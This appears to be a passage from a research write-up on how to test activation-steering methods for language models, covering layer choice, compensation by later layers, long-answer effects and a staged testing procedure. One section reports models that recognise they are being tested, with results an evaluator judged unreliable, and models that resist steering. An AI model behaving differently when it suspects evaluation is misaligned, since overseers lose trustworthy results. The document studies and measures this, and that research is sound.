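A tester can't try every place in a language model where a direction might be found. Davarmanesh and colleagues considered only four tokens and 32 layers, and that still allows about 18 billion billion ways to pick one token per layer. Detection scores don't narrow the choice much. In the empathy study, probes at layers 12 and 16 of a Qwen model both detected empathy perfectly, but steering succeeded 58% of the time at layer 12 and 75% at layer 16.

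Edits in the middle of a network can also cause other layers to compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when one attention layer of a language model was disabled, another layer made up for part of the loss. When this happens, a tester who removes a component and watches the output will underestimate how much the component matters.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that no backup switches on in such cases. They had four language models judge statements as true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carry about half of the verdict. They then varied the signal in those neurons and measured what later units contributed. For most of these units, the contribution followed a straight line:

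E(λ) = a + γλ

Here λ is the strength of the signal, where 1 is normal, 0 is removed and −1 is reversed. Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. A unit with a negative slope works against the signal even when nothing has been edited.

Suppose the main neurons add 10 points to the correct answer and a later unit subtracts 4 in response, so the correct answer leads by 6. Removing the main neurons' signal also removes the later unit's subtraction, because there is no longer a signal to oppose. The lead therefore falls by 6 instead of 10, which can be mistaken for the model repairing 4 points of the damage.

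The researchers fitted straight lines at three strengths, and these lines also predicted the contributions at strengths in between. This is good evidence against a backup that switches on at some threshold, at least for this task. Other causes of compensation may matter elsewhere. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), the normalisation step that rescales each vector could make up for around 30% of an attention head's direct effect. Ahmad and colleagues attributed no more than 4.5% of the compensation they examined to this step, but they studied single neurons on one kind of question.

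SWORDBENCH edits only the final vector, so there are no later layers to compensate for the edit. Later layers might compensate if an image network were edited earlier. A tester could check this by editing a vision transformer at a middle layer and varying the strength of the edit on exact pairs. That would be more informative about language models than another test on the final vector.

### Effects over a long answer

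Steering usually acts on every token the model writes. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) describes how small changes can accumulate across layers and successive tokens until the text deteriorates. To avoid this, its method edits the stored representations of the prompt once, before the answer begins.

The effect can also fade. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models off topic and found that they sometimes interrupted themselves with a phrase such as "wait, that's not right" and returned to the question while the steering was still active. Llama-3.3-70B did this explicitly at a rate of 3.8%, and smaller models did it less often. Disabling 26 autoencoder features reduced the rate of repeated attempts by 25%. An image classifier gives a single answer, so neither effect can occur in tests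 such as SWORDBENCH.

Collateral damage has a direct counterpart in text. One method tested by Herbster and colleagues corrects tokens that fall on the dishonest side of a boundary. In Llama-3.3-70B, neutral tokens fell on that side too, and accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, dropped by 16 points. As with faces that never had eyeglasses, the edit changed inputs that needed no correction, and a test with fixed answers was enough to detect the damage. The same method did little harm when the target was compassion.

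### Concepts without a shared label, and models that recognise a test

Whether a portrait contains eyeglasses does not depend on the encoder that processes it, but whether an answer is known depends on the model. Sadeghi and Becker labelled a question "unknown" if none of a model's six answers to it was correct. This definition is reasonable, but a model with a 15% chance of getting each sampled answer right will still miss all five 44% of the time. The model had declined to answer 68–92% of the questions labelled "unknown", so the direction mostly separates questions that the model would decline from questions it would answer correctly.

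Steering along this direction still had a clear effect. The share of wrong answers that turned into "I don't know" rose by 18 to 44 percentage points among those the model rarely repeated, but by only 2 to 5 points among those it gave consistently. A random direction with the same side effect raised the share among rarely repeated answers by 1 to 9 points, so some of these answers would have changed under steering in any direction. Honesty is even harder to label, because the tester has to establish what the model treats as true before deciding whether the model misreported it.

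Language models can also recognise that someone is testing them. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case Anthropic reported, in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment. The model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable. The paper also cites experiments from 2025 in which changing a model's activations reduced this kind of behaviour and made the outputs more like those in ordinary use.

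A developer might report such an experiment in a system card, the document that describes a new model's abilities and risks. The watermark test is a close parallel because the watermark changes the classifier's answer much as signs of a test change the model's behaviour. An image test could therefore check whether the developer's method finds a direction that works on new examples, whether removing that direction restores the original answers, and whether a control direction does just as well.

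Tests on image datasets can't check the most important claim about steering a language model to stop recognising tests, which is that the steered model behaves as it would in real use. The tester has the clean original of a photograph to compare against, but has no equivalent for the language model, because its behaviour in real use is what the tester is trying to find out. If the steered model behaves worse, it may have stopped recognising the test, or the steering may have made it less careful in general.

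### A staged procedure

A tester who wants to use a method on a language model can start with images and add one difficulty at a time:

1. **Image test.** Run the method on exact pairs, with an unrelated direction as a control, and measure collateral damage on labelled photographs. If it fails while other methods succeed on the same vectors, the fault lies with the method or its settings, and there is little reason to expect it to do better on text. If every method fails, train a new classifier on the altered images first, because the information may be gone.
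2. **Text test with one vector per document.** Run the product-review test from the previous section on a document encoder. A method that passed on images but fails here may depend on how image encoders arrange concepts. Before concluding that, count the examples in each combination of label and concept, since an unbalanced sample produces the same failure.
3. **Text test inside a model that writes.** Keep the answers checkable, with multiple-choice questions or rules that software can verify. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), for example, scores instruction-following with a script. A failure that first appears here points to the choice of token or layer, or to later layers offsetting the edit. Try several tokens, layers and strengths before deciding that the concept can't be steered.
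4. **Open-ended test.** Keep the settings from the previous stage, let the model write full answers to new prompts, and have people grade a sample. If the first sentences show the intended change and later ones don't, the model may be recovering from the steering. If the text gets worse as it goes on, the effect is probably building up. If people and the judge model disagree, fix the scoring before changing the method. If the answers are good on prompts that look like tests and poor on prompts that resemble real use, the model may be recognising the test, or the direction may cover only a narrow version of the concept.

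A tester who changes the strength or layer to pass the open-ended test has to rerun the checkable text tests with the new settings, because the earlier results for side effects no longer apply.
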